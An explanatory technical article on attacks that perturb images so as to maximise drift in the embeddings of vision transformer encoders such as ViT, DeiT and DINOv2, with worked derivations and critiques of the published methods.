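# Attacks on vision transformers that maximise change in the embedding

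## Vision transformers, embeddings and bounded perturbations

A vision transformer (ViT) is a neural network that cuts an image into small square patches and processes them as a sequence, much as a language model processes the words of a sentence. It uses the patches to compute an embedding, a vector of several hundred numbers that represents the whole image. Classifiers, image search engines and many other programs work from embeddings instead of pixels, so a disturbance in the embedding affects all of them.

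An attacker can cause such a disturbance on purpose by altering the pixels slightly, often too little for a viewer to notice. The attacker can push the embedding far from its original value or move it onto the embedding of a different picture. Neither attack needs a class label. Both are based on an older kind of attack that aims to produce a wrong label, and they use the same limits on pixel change and the same optimisation method.

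### One image through ViT-B/16

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the vision transformer as an image classifier. In the name of its ViT-B/16 model, B stands for the Base size and 16 is the side of each square patch in pixels. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels enters the model as 150,528 numbers, three colour values for each pixel. The model cuts the image into a 14 by 14 grid of 196 patches, each containing 768 numbers. A learned linear projection then maps each patch to a new vector, called a patch token, which also has 768 numbers. The two sizes happen to match in this model; ViT-Large maps the same patches to 1,024 numbers.

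The model then places one more vector at the front of the sequence, the class token, whose starting value is the same for every image. It also adds a learned position vector to each of the 197 tokens, because the layers that follow have no other way to tell the top left corner from the bottom right. The tokens pass through 12 blocks, each of which performs two steps:

z′ = MSA(LN(z)) + z

z_next = MLP(LN(z′)) + z′

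LN is layer normalisation, which rescales each token's vector to a standard mean and spread. MSA is multi-head self-attention, the only step in which tokens exchange information. It computes a query, a key and a value vector for each token. It then takes the inner product of a token's query with the keys of all 197 tokens, divides by a constant, and converts the results into weights that add up to one. The token receives the weighted average of all the values. ViT-B does this in twelve parallel attention heads, each using vectors of 64 numbers, and joins the results. These heads are different from the task-specific heads described below. The MLP is a pair of linear layers with a nonlinear function between them. It works on each token separately, expanding its vector from 768 numbers to 3,072 and shrinking it back to 768.

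The "+ z" and "+ z′" terms are residual connections, so each step adds a correction to a token rather than replacing it. A disturbance that enters at the first layer can therefore travel forward both by staying unchanged in the sum and by altering the corrections that later steps compute.

After the twelfth block, the model normalises the class token once more, and the resulting 768 numbers are the embedding. A classifier for ImageNet, a public collection of about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes, needs only one more linear layer to turn the embedding into 1,000 scores. That layer has about 769,000 parameters, under one per cent of the model's 86 million. Its only input is the embedding, so the picture affects the label only through the information that attention has transferred from the 196 patch tokens to the class token.

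### What DeiT changes

Dosovitskiy and colleagues got better results by first training on JFT-300M, Google's in-house set of 303 million labelled images, than by training on ImageNet alone. *Training data-efficient image transformers & distillation through attention* (Touvron, Cord and colleagues, 2020) introduced DeiT-B, which has the same layers as ViT-B but a different training method. Trained only on ImageNet, DeiT-B classifies 81.8% of the ImageNet test images correctly, compared with 77.9% for ViT-B/16 trained on the same data and tested at a higher resolution.

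The gain comes from a training recipe that heavily alters the images by randomly distorting them, erasing parts of them, blending pairs together and pasting pieces of one into another. The recipe also skips randomly chosen blocks during training, softens the labels a little, and uses a much smaller weight decay (a penalty on large weights) than the original ViT. The smaller versions, DeiT-S and DeiT-Ti, also have 12 blocks, but their embeddings have 384 and 192 numbers. ViT-B and DeiT-B have exactly the same layer structure, so any difference in how they react to the same perturbation must come from the training.

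A second version, the distilled DeiT, differs in structure because it carries an extra token, the distillation token, through all 12 blocks beside the class token. The class token learns to predict the true label, while the distillation token learns to predict the label chosen by a teacher, here a convolutional network (an older type of image model, built from small local filters). Each token has its own linear head, and at test time the model adds the two heads' probabilities. Touvron and colleagues compared the two tokens by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. It was 0.06 at the input and 0.93 after the last layer. With two ordinary class tokens instead, the similarity rose to 0.999 and accuracy did not improve, so the distillation token contributes something that a second class token does not. A distilled DeiT has, in effect,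 two similar but not identical embeddings, so anyone experimenting on one has to specify which embedding they attack and which they measure.

### Encoder and head

The encoder is the part of the model that turns an image into vectors, and the head is the small part that turns those vectors into an answer for some task. In *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models*, Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues (2025) write the encoder as f and the head as g, so the output for an image x is g(f(x)). For classification, g can be a single matrix. Segmentation, the task of labelling every pixel, depends on where things are in the image, so Pulfer and colleagues join the class token to each patch token, enlarge the grid of patches to the size of the image and apply one convolution.

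Training an encoder takes far more computation than training a head. The largest model of Dosovitskiy and colleagues took 2,500 core-days to train on Google's TPU chips. Most developers instead download a public encoder, freeze it (leave its weights unchanged) and train only a head. *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) notes that sharing a frozen encoder also saves a good deal of computation, especially on small devices, because one pass of an image through it can serve several tasks at once. The paper lists multimodal models, video understanding, 3D reconstruction and robotics among the applications that use the output of pre-trained transformers.

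Their own encoder, DINOv3, quickly came into use for specialised tasks. *Exploiting DINOv3-Based Self-Supervised Features for Robust Few-Shot Medical Image Segmentation* (2026) describes SegDINO, a medical system that adds a small decoder to a frozen DINOv3. Other developers also adapt the encoder. *DINOv3 Beats Specialized Detectors* (2026) pairs DINOv3 with a light convolutional head to find manipulated regions in photographs, and adapts the encoder by retraining it in full or by using LoRA, which trains small additional matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged.

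Public encoders are attractive targets because a perturbation that disturbs one may also disturb every system built on it, including systems whose heads the attacker has never seen.

### How the encoders learn

Encoders with nearly the same layers can learn from very different signals. Supervised ViT and DeiT models learn from class labels. The other encoders in common use do not:

- DINO, which Caron, Touvron and colleagues (2021), in *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*, trained without any labels, learns by making a student network reproduce, from one crop of an image, the output that a teacher network (a running average of the student's own past weights) gives for another crop.
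- DINOv2, from Oquab, Darcet and colleagues (2023), in *DINOv2*, adds a second objective, in which the student has to match the teacher's output for patches that the training procedure has hidden from it, and uses 142 million curated images.
- The masked autoencoder (MAE) of He, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners*, learns by reconstruction: the encoder receives only the visible quarter or so of an image's patches, and a light decoder fills in the missing pixels.
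- CLIP learns from images paired with captions, through what Siméoni and colleagues describe as a contrastive loss with jointly trained caption representations, which draws the embedding of an image towards that of its own caption and away from the others.

These differences determine what an embedding can be used for without further training. Oquab and colleagues point out that MAE features need supervised fine-tuning to perform well, whereas DINOv2 features do not. Caron and colleagues tested DINO with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which has no trained head. It finds the stored images whose embeddings are closest to the new image's and predicts the class by a vote among their labels. With ViT-B/16 this reached 76.1% accuracy on ImageNet, against 78.2% for a trained linear head. In such an encoder, the distances between embeddings already carry most of the class information, and moving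 an embedding changes which images count as similar. A result measured on a supervised ViT may well not hold for DINOv2 or CLIP, even when the layers are the same.

### Adversarial examples and the size of a change

An adversarial example is a natural input with a small, deliberately computed change that makes a model's output wrong. The attacker adds a change δ to a clean image x and submits x + δ, with a limit on δ to keep the two images alike. Without this limit, the problem would be trivial because the attacker could submit a different photograph.

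The usual limit is a perturbation bound, written ε, on a norm of δ. A norm expresses the size of a list of numbers as a single number. The l-infinity norm is the largest change to any one colour value. With colours on a scale from 0 to 1, a bound of 8/255 allows every colour value in the image to change by up to 8 of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file. The l2 norm is the Euclidean length of δ, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A bound on this norm limits the overall change, which the attacker can concentrate in a few pixels or spread across all of them.

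Papers differ in the size of perturbation they allow. Pulfer and colleagues use an l-infinity bound of 8/255. *TESSER* (Guesmi and Shafique, 2025) uses 16/255, as did earlier work on attacks meant to transfer to other models. *Reveal of Vision Transformers Robustness against Adversarial Attacks* (Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and Déforges, 2021) runs its main iterative attack at 1, 2 and 4/255, and separately under l2 bounds from 0.5 to 5.

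Some papers set the budget as a peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) instead, a measure of image quality in decibels on which higher values mean smaller changes:

PSNR = 20 · log₁₀(peak value / root-mean-square change)

Pulfer and colleagues aim for 40 dB. On a 0 to 1 scale the peak value is 1, so 40 dB corresponds to a root-mean-square change of 0.01, or about 2.6/255. (Their printed formula combines a peak of 255 with pixels between 0 and 1. Taken literally, it would give a root-mean-square change of 2.55 at 40 dB, more than the whole range from black to white, so the peak and pixels have to be on the same scale.) The l2 norm is the root-mean-square change multiplied by the square root of the number of values. For 150,528 values the square root is about 388, so 40 dB corresponds to an l2 distance of about 3.9.

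An l-infinity bound does not fix the other two measures, but it does limit them. The extreme case is an attack that moves every colour value by the full ε. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels this gives:

| l-infinity bound | Largest possible l2 distance | Lowest possible PSNR |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 1.5 | 48.1 dB |
| 2/255 | 3.0 | 42.1 dB |
| 4/255 | 6.1 | 36.1 dB |
| 8/255 | 12.2 | 30.1 dB |
| 16/255 | 24.3 | 24.0 dB |

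An attack held to both 8/255 and 40 dB is much weaker than one held to 8/255 alone, because only about a tenth of the colour values could change by the full 8/255. An l2 limit of 3.9 alone would let an attacker flip fifteen colour values from 0 to 1 and leave the rest untouched. Two papers that both describe their perturbations as small may have limits that differ several times over, so these conversions are needed before comparing their results.

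### Projected gradient descent

Most attackers find a harmful δ within the bound by using the gradient of a loss, a number that measures how badly the model does on the image. The usual loss for a classifier is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct class y. Training adjusts the weights to reduce this loss, whereas an attacker keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the pixels to increase it.

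The simplest method takes one step. It computes how the loss responds to each colour value and moves every value by ε in whichever direction raises the loss. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the case for projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many smaller steps:

x_next = Π( x_now + α · sign(∇L) )

Here ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which the attacker computes by backpropagating through the head, the 12 blocks and the patch projection. The update uses only the gradient's sign, so every value moves up or down by the same step α. The projection Π then returns the image to the permitted region. Under an l-infinity bound, it clips each value to within ε of the original, and attackers also keep all values between 0 and 1. Under an l2 bound, it shortens δ if its norm exceeds the bound.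 Guesmi and Shafique, for example, take ten steps of 1.6/255 under a bound of 16/255, so a value that moves in the same direction every time reaches the limit at the last step.

PGD is not guaranteed to find the worst perturbation. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would do much better. Their experiments used MNIST and CIFAR-10, two sets of very small images, and came three years before ViT, so applying the conjecture to transformers is an extrapolation. PGD nevertheless remains the standard tool.

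Computing the gradient also requires access to the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the architecture and all the weights, and can compute ∇L exactly. In a black-box attack, the attacker can at most submit images and observe outputs. Black-box attackers often compute the perturbation on a surrogate, a different model that they do have access to, and hope that it also works on the target. A perturbation that does is said to transfer. Terminology varies somewhat, and Aldahdooh and colleagues call an attack through a surrogate gray-box when the attacker knows the target's training data but not its architecture.

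Systems built on public encoders fall between the two cases, because anyone can download f while g stays private. An attacker in that position cannot use cross-entropy directly, because they have no head to differentiate through and often no label y. The remaining option is to define the loss on f(x) itself.

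## How drift is measured and maximised

An attacker who has an encoder but no head and no label can still compute how far the embedding of a changed image lies from the embedding of the original. A drift attack makes this difference as large as the perturbation bound allows. In its most common form, the attacker looks for the change δ that solves

minimise cos(f(x + δ), f(x)) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

where cos is the cosine similarity, the inner product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. The alternative is to maximise the l2 distance ‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖ under the same bound. In both cases the clean image supplies the reference, f(x), so the attacker needs no other information about it. Pulfer and colleagues call this an untargeted task-agnostic attack.

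They also mention the reverse problem, which is to find the smallest δ that brings the cosine below some threshold. They prefer a fixed budget because it makes different attacks easier to compare. (One sentence in the paper describes the threshold version as the one they chose, but their algorithm works with a fixed budget.)

### Cosine, distance and centring

Write z for the clean embedding and z′ for the perturbed one. Cosine depends only on the angle between them, while distance also depends on their lengths:

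‖z′ − z‖² = ‖z‖² + ‖z′‖² − 2 ‖z‖ ‖z′‖ cos(z′, z)

If both vectors have the same length R, the squared distance between them is 2R²(1 − cos), so any change that lowers the cosine also raises the distance. Vision transformers come fairly close to this case. Their final layer normalisation gives every 768-number vector a length of √768, or about 27.7, before applying a learned scale and shift to each number, which can make the lengths differ. In an encoder without final layer normalisation, an attack could greatly increase the distance just by making the embedding longer, without changing its direction.

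Cosine has a different weakness. It can be high for unrelated images because their embeddings often have a large part in common. Suppose the average embedding over many images is (10, 0) and two images have the embeddings (10, 1) and (10, −1). Their cosine is 99/101, or about 0.98, so they look almost identical. Centring subtracts the average first, which leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), whose cosine is −1, the lowest possible value.

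The table below takes (10, 1) as the clean embedding and compares three possible results of an attack:

| Perturbed embedding | Raw cosine | Centred cosine | l2 distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| (10, −1) | 0.98 | −1 | 2 |
| (10, 3) | 0.98 | 1 | 2 |
| (20, 2) | 1 | 0.20 | 10.05 |

Raw cosine and distance cannot distinguish the first two rows, although one perturbation has reversed the part of the embedding specific to the image and the other has exaggerated it. In the third row, the vector has doubled in length, which leaves raw cosine unchanged.

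When a linear head takes the embedding as input, the average embedding can reasonably be ignored. A head with weights W and bias b maps an embedding z to Wz + b = W(z − μ) + (Wμ + b), where μ is the average embedding. The term Wμ + b is the same for every image, so all differences in scores between images come from z − μ.

The size of the average also determines what a given raw cosine means. Suppose μ has length m, and each embedding differs from it by a vector of length r perpendicular to μ. If the centred cosine between two embeddings is c, their raw cosine is

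(m² + r²c) / (m² + r²)

When m equals r, two unrelated images (c = 0) have a raw cosine of 0.5, and an attack that completely reverses the centred embedding lowers the raw cosine only to 0. When m is ten times r, unrelated images have a raw cosine of 0.99. A raw cosine reported after an attack is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the typical raw cosine between unrelated images.

Pulfer and colleagues looked at how large the average is in practice. They computed it over the ImageNet validation set for Base and Large encoders, joining the class token to the average patch token. In every model the average varied a great deal from one dimension to another. It was notably far from the origin in DINO ViT-B, CAE ViT-B and MSN ViT-L. (CAE and MSN are two more encoders trained without labels. CAE predicts the representations of hidden patches from the visible ones. MSN trains a student that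 sees a partly hidden view of an image to match a teacher's output for another view.)

They then ran the attack with and without centring on four Base-size encoders. The linear heads came from training on ImageNet, and the test images from Imagenette, a set of ten easily recognised ImageNet classes. Pulfer and colleagues report these accuracies, in per cent:

| Encoder | Clean images | Attack with centring | Attack without centring |
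|---|---|---|---|
| DINO ViT-B | 85.0 | 5.4 | 5.6 |
| DINOv2 ViT-B | 90.5 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| MAE ViT-B | 71.5 | 6.2 | 9.2 |
| MSN ViT-B | 85.8 | 9.9 | 10.4 |

Centring made the attack stronger on all four encoders, as they point out. But the gain was 3 points for MAE and half a point or less for the others, in attacks that caused drops of more than 60 points with or without centring. The table gives no measure of spread, so the smallest differences could be noise. DINO ViT-B, which they single out for its large average, gained only 0.2 points. These gains seem too small to justify calling cosine without centring unsuitable for the loss, as they do. All four encoders are self-supervised, so the ablation doesn't show how much centring matters for a supervised ViT or DeiT.

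The choice matters more when comparing published drift values. *Robustness Tokens* (Pulfer, Belousov and Voloshynovskiy, 2025), a paper about a defence, reports raw cosine after a 30-step drift attack with an l-infinity bound of 8/255 and a PSNR of at least 40 dB, using both the class token and the patch tokens. The cosine fell to between 0.01 and 0.12 for eight versions of the self-supervised encoder DINOv2, and to −0.02, 0.13 and 0.10 for the Base, Large and Huge sizes of OpenCLIP, an open reimplementation of CLIP. It fell to 0.16 for the supervised DeiT-III Base, a later model in the DeiT line. The supervised model's slightly higher value may mean that its embedding moved less or only that its embedding has a larger common part. Telling which would require the average embedding of each model.

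For DINOv2 ViT-S, *Robustness Tokens* reports a value of 0.09 at 40 dB. In *Task-Agnostic Attacks*, Pulfer and colleagues report −0.8 for the same model, also at 40 dB, after an attack on its class token. The two experiments differ in tokens, images, number of steps and objective, so the gap between these values doesn't measure how much better one attack is than the other.

### The algorithm, line by line

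The method of Pulfer and colleagues is PGD with the cosine in place of the classification loss. In the notation used here, it runs as follows:

1. Compute the embeddings of a set of training images and average them to get μ.
2. Set the attacked image x_a equal to the clean image x.
3. Compute the reference f(x) − μ and hold it constant from here on.
4. Compute the current centred embedding f(x_a) − μ.
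5. Compute the loss L, the cosine between the current centred embedding and the reference.
6. Update the image: x_a ← x_a − α∇L, where ∇L is the gradient of L with respect to the pixels.
7. Return x_a to the permitted region around x.
8. Repeat steps 4 to 7 a fixed number of times, then output x_a.

Step 6 has a minus sign because the attacker is lowering the loss, whereas a label attack raises its loss. Each repetition requires one forward and one backward pass through the encoder. Computing the average requires only forward passes, and the attacker can reuse it for every image.

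Pulfer and colleagues take 50 steps with α = 0.0004 under their bound of 8/255. Before testing, they round the result to the 256 levels of an ordinary image file, save it as a PNG and load it again. This is useful because rounding erases any change smaller than half a level, and the attack has to survive that to work on real files.

Anyone repeating the experiment needs to take care with two of the printed lines. The first is the update in step 6, which uses the gradient itself where standard PGD uses only its sign. Given the settings, the experiment is unlikely to have used this update. With small gradient steps, the loss falls by about α‖∇L‖² per step, and because it is a cosine, it can fall by at most 2 over the whole run. With 50 steps of α = 0.0004, this limits the total path of the image to an l2 length of about 0.2, far short of the 3.9 that corresponds to 40 dB. A sign update fits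 much better, since it can move each colour value by up to 50 × 0.0004 = 0.02, or 5.1/255. The change would then never reach the 8/255 bound, and the 40 dB target would be the real limit.

The second is the starting point in step 2.

### Why the clean image is a bad place to start

A cosine cannot exceed 1, and it equals 1 when x_a is the clean image. The attack therefore starts at the very top of the function that it wants to descend, where the slope is zero. The gradient of cos(z′, z) with respect to z′ is

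z / (‖z′‖ ‖z‖) − cos(z′, z) · z′ / ‖z′‖²

At z′ = z, both terms equal z/‖z‖², so they cancel. Backpropagation multiplies the resulting zero vector by the encoder's derivatives, so the gradient at every pixel is zero. Centring does not change this, because the same calculation holds with z − μ in place of z.

Squared distance has the same problem. At the clean image, z′ = z, so the squared distance is at its minimum of 0 and its gradient with respect to z′, 2(z′ − z), is also 0. The unsquared distance has no well-defined gradient there because it has a sharp point, like the tip of a cone.

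Cross-entropy, by contrast, has the gradient p − e_y with respect to the classifier's scores, where p is the list of predicted probabilities and e_y has a 1 for the correct class y and 0 everywhere else. This gradient is zero only if the classifier gives the correct class a probability of exactly 1, so a label attack can start from the clean image and normally has a useful direction from the first step.

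In exact arithmetic, then, the algorithm as printed would return the clean image after 50 steps. The accuracies above show that the attack did change the images, so something in the implementation must have moved it away from the clean image, where the gradient is zero. This could be a random start that the paper leaves out, or rounding error. Calculating the cosine on a computer usually leaves a tiny nonzero gradient, and if the update uses only the sign, even a tiny gradient produces a full step of α. Rounding error would not start the attack with squared distance, because subtracting two identical embeddings gives exactly 0, and the sign of 0 is 0. The public code that Pulfer and colleagues link to should show both the starting point and the form of the update.

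An attack using the objective in *Robustness Tokens* would get stuck in the same way. Pulfer and colleagues include a term for the squared difference between the two images to keep the perturbation small, but the gradient of that term is also zero at the clean image. The printed formula also has a sign error. It subtracts the term from a quantity that the attack minimises, which would reward larger changes, whereas the text describes penalising them.

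The safe solution is to start from x plus a small random change within the bound. Mądry and colleagues used random starts to test whether PGD kept finding similar maxima, but a drift attack needs one to move away from x at all.

### Which small change moves the embedding most

The gradient is zero at the start, so the usual first-order approximation cannot give the best direction, but a second-order approximation can.

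It uses the Jacobian J of the encoder, the table of derivatives of every number in the embedding with respect to every colour value. For ViT-B/16 this table has 768 rows and 150,528 columns. Khrulkov and Oseledets (2017), in *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*, built an attack on the fact that, for a small change δ,

f(x + δ) − f(x) ≈ Jδ

Applying this to the cosine takes three steps. First, split Jδ into a part of size a along z and a part perpendicular to z. Let P be the matrix that removes the part along z, so the perpendicular part is PJδ. Second, the perturbed embedding has length ‖z‖ + a in the direction of z and ‖PJδ‖ across it, so by Pythagoras

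cos = 1 / √(1 + t²), where t = ‖PJδ‖ / (‖z‖ + a)

Third, when t is small, 1/√(1 + t²) is close to 1 − ½t², and a is negligible beside ‖z‖. This gives

1 − cos ≈ ½ ‖PJδ‖² / ‖z‖²

Doubling a small perturbation therefore quadruples the drift, whereas a classification loss initially changes in proportion to the perturbation. The squared distance is about ‖Jδ‖², without the P that appears in the other drift objective, so it also counts movement along z.

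Under an l2 bound of ε, the best small perturbation is the right singular vector of PJ with the largest singular value, scaled to length ε. A matrix's right singular vectors are perpendicular input directions, and the singular value of each is the factor by which the matrix stretches a change in that direction. If the largest singular value is σ, the drift, 1 − cos, is about ½(εσ/‖z‖)².

Suppose an embedding is z = (1, 0, 0) and the perturbation has an l2 bound of 0.1. One direction in pixel space moves the second coordinate with a sensitivity of 3, and another moves the third coordinate with a sensitivity of 0.5. A perturbation of size 0.1 in the first direction gives (1, 0.3, 0), which has a cosine similarity to z of 0.958. The same size in the second direction gives (1, 0, 0.05), with a cosine similarity of 0.999. The approximation gives 0.955 for the first case, so it is already slightly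 off at this size.

If a third pixel direction moved the first coordinate with a sensitivity of 5, an attack that maximises distance would use it, because it would take the embedding to (1.5, 0, 0), a distance of 0.5. The cosine would stay at 1.

The same formula shows why a random start is enough. Near the clean image, the gradient of the drift at δ is JᵀPJδ/‖z‖², where Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns swapped. This gradient is zero at δ = 0 but not at a random δ. In the example, a start of 0.01 in each of the two useful directions gives a gradient with parts in the ratio 9 to 0.25, or 36 to 1, so a single gradient calculation strongly favours the sensitive direction. Repeatedly multiplying a vector by JᵀPJ and rescaling it is the power method, which finds the top singular vector. In an image with 150,528 colour values, a random start typically has about 1/388 of its length along any given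 direction. The attack can still amplify this small component, but it needs more repetitions.

Khrulkov and Oseledets note that if δ is the best small change, −δ is exactly as good at this level of approximation. This is another difference from label attacks, where reversing a small harmful change would normally make the classifier more confident in the right answer. For larger perturbations, the two signs can give different results, which is one reason to run a drift attack from several random starts and keep the best result.

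Most papers use an l-infinity bound, for which the ordinary singular vector is not the exact answer. Khrulkov and Oseledets use a generalised power method that works for other norms. When the pixels have an l-infinity bound and the change in the embedding is measured by its ordinary length, each iteration replaces the perturbation δ with ε times the sign of JᵀJδ, or of JᵀPJδ for the cosine. This is a full-size PGD sign step. PGD with sign steps is therefore a natural way to look for the best small change under this bound too, though neither method is certain to find it.

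Their own experiments, on convolutional networks, looked for a single perturbation that disturbs a chosen hidden layer on many images at once. They estimated that storing the Jacobian J for 64 images and an early layer of VGG-19 would take about 30 terabytes. The power method avoids this because it needs only products with J and Jᵀ, which can be computed by automatic differentiation. Using 64 images and no labels, they found perturbations of at most 10 levels out of 255 that changed the predictions of all three networks tested on more than 40% of 50,000 images, and on 60% for VGG-19. A larger singular value, which means a larger shift in the hidden layer, did not reliably change more predictions. In VGG-16, the perturbation for one layer had a singular value of about 1,166 and changed 52% of predictions, while the perturbation for another had a value of about 6,283 and changed 50%.

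The formula may also explain why centring made so little difference in the ablation. With centring, P removes the part of the movement along z − μ instead of the part along z. In two dimensions this can make a large difference, because P leaves only one direction. In 768 dimensions, each version leaves 767 directions, and at least 766 of them are common to both. Unless the encoder is especially sensitive in one of the few directions that differ, both attacks start almost the same way. Centring also changes the divisor from ‖z‖² to ‖z − μ‖², which affects the size of the gradient but not its sign.

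The Jacobian J describes only the effect of small changes. A cosine near 0 is far outside that range, because the embedding has turned through about a right angle and J has changed along the way. Drift attacks therefore recompute the gradient dozens of times instead of taking one large step along the first singular vector. The section on how drift grows through the layers covers measurements of these Jacobians in ViT and DeiT.

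### Pulling towards a dissimilar image

Another way to avoid getting stuck is to give the attack somewhere to go. Luo, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Frequency-driven Imperceptible Adversarial Attack on Semantic Similarity*, did this with an attack that pushes an embedding away from its original position and also pulls it towards the embedding of another image. For each image in a batch, the attack minimises

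max(0, s_own − s_other)

where s_own is the cosine between the perturbed and the clean embedding, and s_other is the lowest cosine between the perturbed embedding and any other image in the batch. The attack recalculates all the similarities at each step, so the image that it pulls towards can change. It needs no labels, only a batch of other pictures. Luo and colleagues wanted an attack that would still work on images from categories unknown to the classifier.

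Their algorithm also starts at the clean image, but this does not stall the attack. The gradient of s_own is zero there, but the gradient of s_other generally is not, so the s_other term moves the embedding first and the s_own term contributes once the embedding has left its starting point.

Because the loss is a maximum with 0, it reaches 0 and the attack stops when the embedding is as close to the other image as to its own. A pure drift attack would continue until it ran out of steps. Luo and colleagues also weight the two similarities, and adjust the weights during the run so that the similarity further from its goal has more influence. With their default settings, an s_own of 0.5 gets a weight of 0.3 and an s_other of 0.2 gets a weight of 1. The weighted difference is then 0.15 − 0.20 = −0.05, so the attack stops even though the embedding is still closer to its own image.

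Stopping early keeps the changes small. On CIFAR-10, the attack changed the predicted class of a ResNet-20, a convolutional network, in 99.96% of cases with an average l2 change of 0.29. PGD averaged 1.28, but it only kept changes within a bound of 8/255 and didn't try to minimise them. The Carlini-Wagner attack, a label attack that looks for the smallest change that works, is a fairer comparison and averaged 0.39. On CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 classes, the gap was narrower, at 0.48 against 0.52 for Carlini-Wagner. A second version of the attack also penalises changes to the coarse content of the image, which confines the perturbation mostly to edges and textures. It reduced the average change on CIFAR-10 to 0.26.

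Luo and colleagues tested ResNets and counted changed labels without reporting how far the embeddings moved. Their results show that pushing and pulling on embeddings is an efficient way to fool a convolutional classifier, but not whether the extra pull would produce more drift in a vision transformer than a plain drift attack with a random start. A plain drift attack can, in principle, reach any embedding the perturbation limit allows, whereas an attack that also steers towards a particular picture has to compromise between the two aims.

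### Changes made directly to internal vectors

The names for these attacks are not settled. Luo and colleagues use "feature space attack" for earlier methods that alter an image until its representation resembles that of another image. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, use "representation-space attack" for something quite different, which is adding a change directly to a vector inside the model. For a model that computes a representation φ(x) and then applies a linear head w, they compare

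w · φ(x + δ) with w · (φ(x) + δ)

A drift attack changes only the image, although its loss is computed on the embedding. Editing the embedding directly is a different kind of attack, which requires access to the running model. The encoder also limits what a drift attack can achieve. A small change to the image can move the embedding far only in directions where the encoder's Jacobian has large singular values, while someone editing the embedding itself can move it equally far in any direction.

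The distinction matters because Gupta and colleagues found that changes made directly to internal vectors mostly fail to transfer. They trained ten ResNet18 classifiers that differed only in their random seed. Input perturbations worked about as well, or slightly less well, on networks not used to compute them. Changes to inner layers worked on the attacked networks but hardly at all on the others, apart from some success at the first layer. This result does not show that drift attacks fail to transfer, although the name could easily suggest that it does.

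Their mathematical argument does imply, though, that drift can depend on the coordinates a network uses to store its representations. They consider two networks that use different coordinates but give the same output for every image, because each head is adjusted to compensate. Any change to the image then has the same effect on both outputs, but the drift may differ. If the coordinates differ only by a rotation, all distances and raw cosines stay the same. But suppose the second network stores the sensitive coordinate from the earlier example at a tenth of its size, and its head multiplies it by ten. The two sensitivities change from 3 and 0.5 to 0.3 and 0.5, so a drift attack on the second network would choose the other direction, even though both networks still give the same outputs.

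## How drift differs from misclassification

Drift includes movement of the embedding in any direction, while the label depends only on which class has the highest score. An attack can therefore move the embedding a long way without changing the label, even when a very small movement in another direction would change it.

### A head with two classes

Suppose an encoder produces embeddings of three numbers, and a linear head without bias terms chooses between two classes. Each class has a class vector, and its score is the inner product of that vector with the embedding. Let the class vectors be A = (1, 0, 0) and B = (0, 1, 0). The clean embedding (2, 1, 0) then scores 2 for A and 1 for B, so the label is A. The table compares three places to which an attack might move it:

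| Perturbed embedding | Cosine with the clean one | l2 distance | Score of A | Score of B | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1, 5) | 0.41 | 5 | 2 | 1 | A |
| (2, −1, 0) | 0.60 | 2 | 2 | −1 | A |
| (1.4, 1.6, 0) | 0.93 | 0.85 | 1.4 | 1.6 | B |

In the first row, the embedding has turned by about 66 degrees, but only its third number has changed. Both class vectors have a zero there, so the scores stay the same. In the second row, the scores change, but A wins by 3 points instead of 1, so the classifier is more confident in the original label. Only the last row has a new label, and it has by far the least drift.

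Real heads also allow movement like that in the first row. The label depends only on the differences between scores, which depend on the differences between class vectors. With ten classes, the differences between class vectors span at most nine directions. A ViT-B embedding has 768 numbers, so it can move in at least 759 independent directions without changing any score differences. An ImageNet head has 1,000 classes, enough to span all 768 directions, so any movement may change some of the scores, but the label stays the same unless another class's score becomes the highest.

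### The smallest move that flips a label

For a linear head, the minimum movement needed to change the label has a simple formula. Let z be the clean embedding, w_A and w_B the class vectors, and b_A and b_B the biases. The margin of A over B is

m = (w_A − w_B) · z + b_A − b_B

If the embedding moves by d, the margin becomes m + (w_A − w_B) · d. For B to catch up with A, the second term has to be −m or lower. The size of an inner product is at most the product of the two lengths (the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality), so this requires

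‖d‖ ≥ m / ‖w_A − w_B‖

The shortest move that reaches a tie is d = −m (w_A − w_B) / ‖w_A − w_B‖². In the example, m is 1 and w_A − w_B is (1, −1, 0), with length √2, so the embedding has to move at least 0.71, and the shortest route takes it to (1.5, 1.5, 0). With more than two classes, the minimum distance to a tie is the smallest of these distances over all the classes other than A. The class that gives the smallest distance isn't always the one with the second-highest score, because the score gap can close faster per unit of movement when a class's vector is farther from w_A.

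When there are no biases, the limit also holds for the cosine. The label cannot change as long as the cosine between the clean and the perturbed embedding stays above

√(1 − m² / (‖z‖² ‖w_A − w_B‖²))

which is 0.949 in the example. A changed label therefore proves that there has been at least a certain amount of drift. No such rule works in the other direction, since even very large drift can leave the label as it was.

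An attacker changes pixels and can't choose d freely, so the best attack also depends on the encoder's Jacobian J. A small perturbation δ changes the margin by about (w_A − w_B) · Jδ. Under an l2 bound, the best small perturbation for changing the label is therefore along Jᵀ(w_B − w_A). The best one for causing drift is along the top singular vector of PJ, which does not depend on the head.

Suppose an image has the embedding (2, 1, 0) and the label A. One pixel moves the second number of the embedding with a sensitivity of 0.5, and another moves the third number with a sensitivity of 3. Under an l2 bound of 2.2, a label attack changes the first pixel by the full 2.2 and reaches (2, 2.1, 0), which has the label B but still has a cosine of 0.94 with the original embedding. A drift attack changes the second pixel by the full 2.2 and reaches (2, 1, 6.6), which lowers the cosine to 0.32 but keeps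 the label A.

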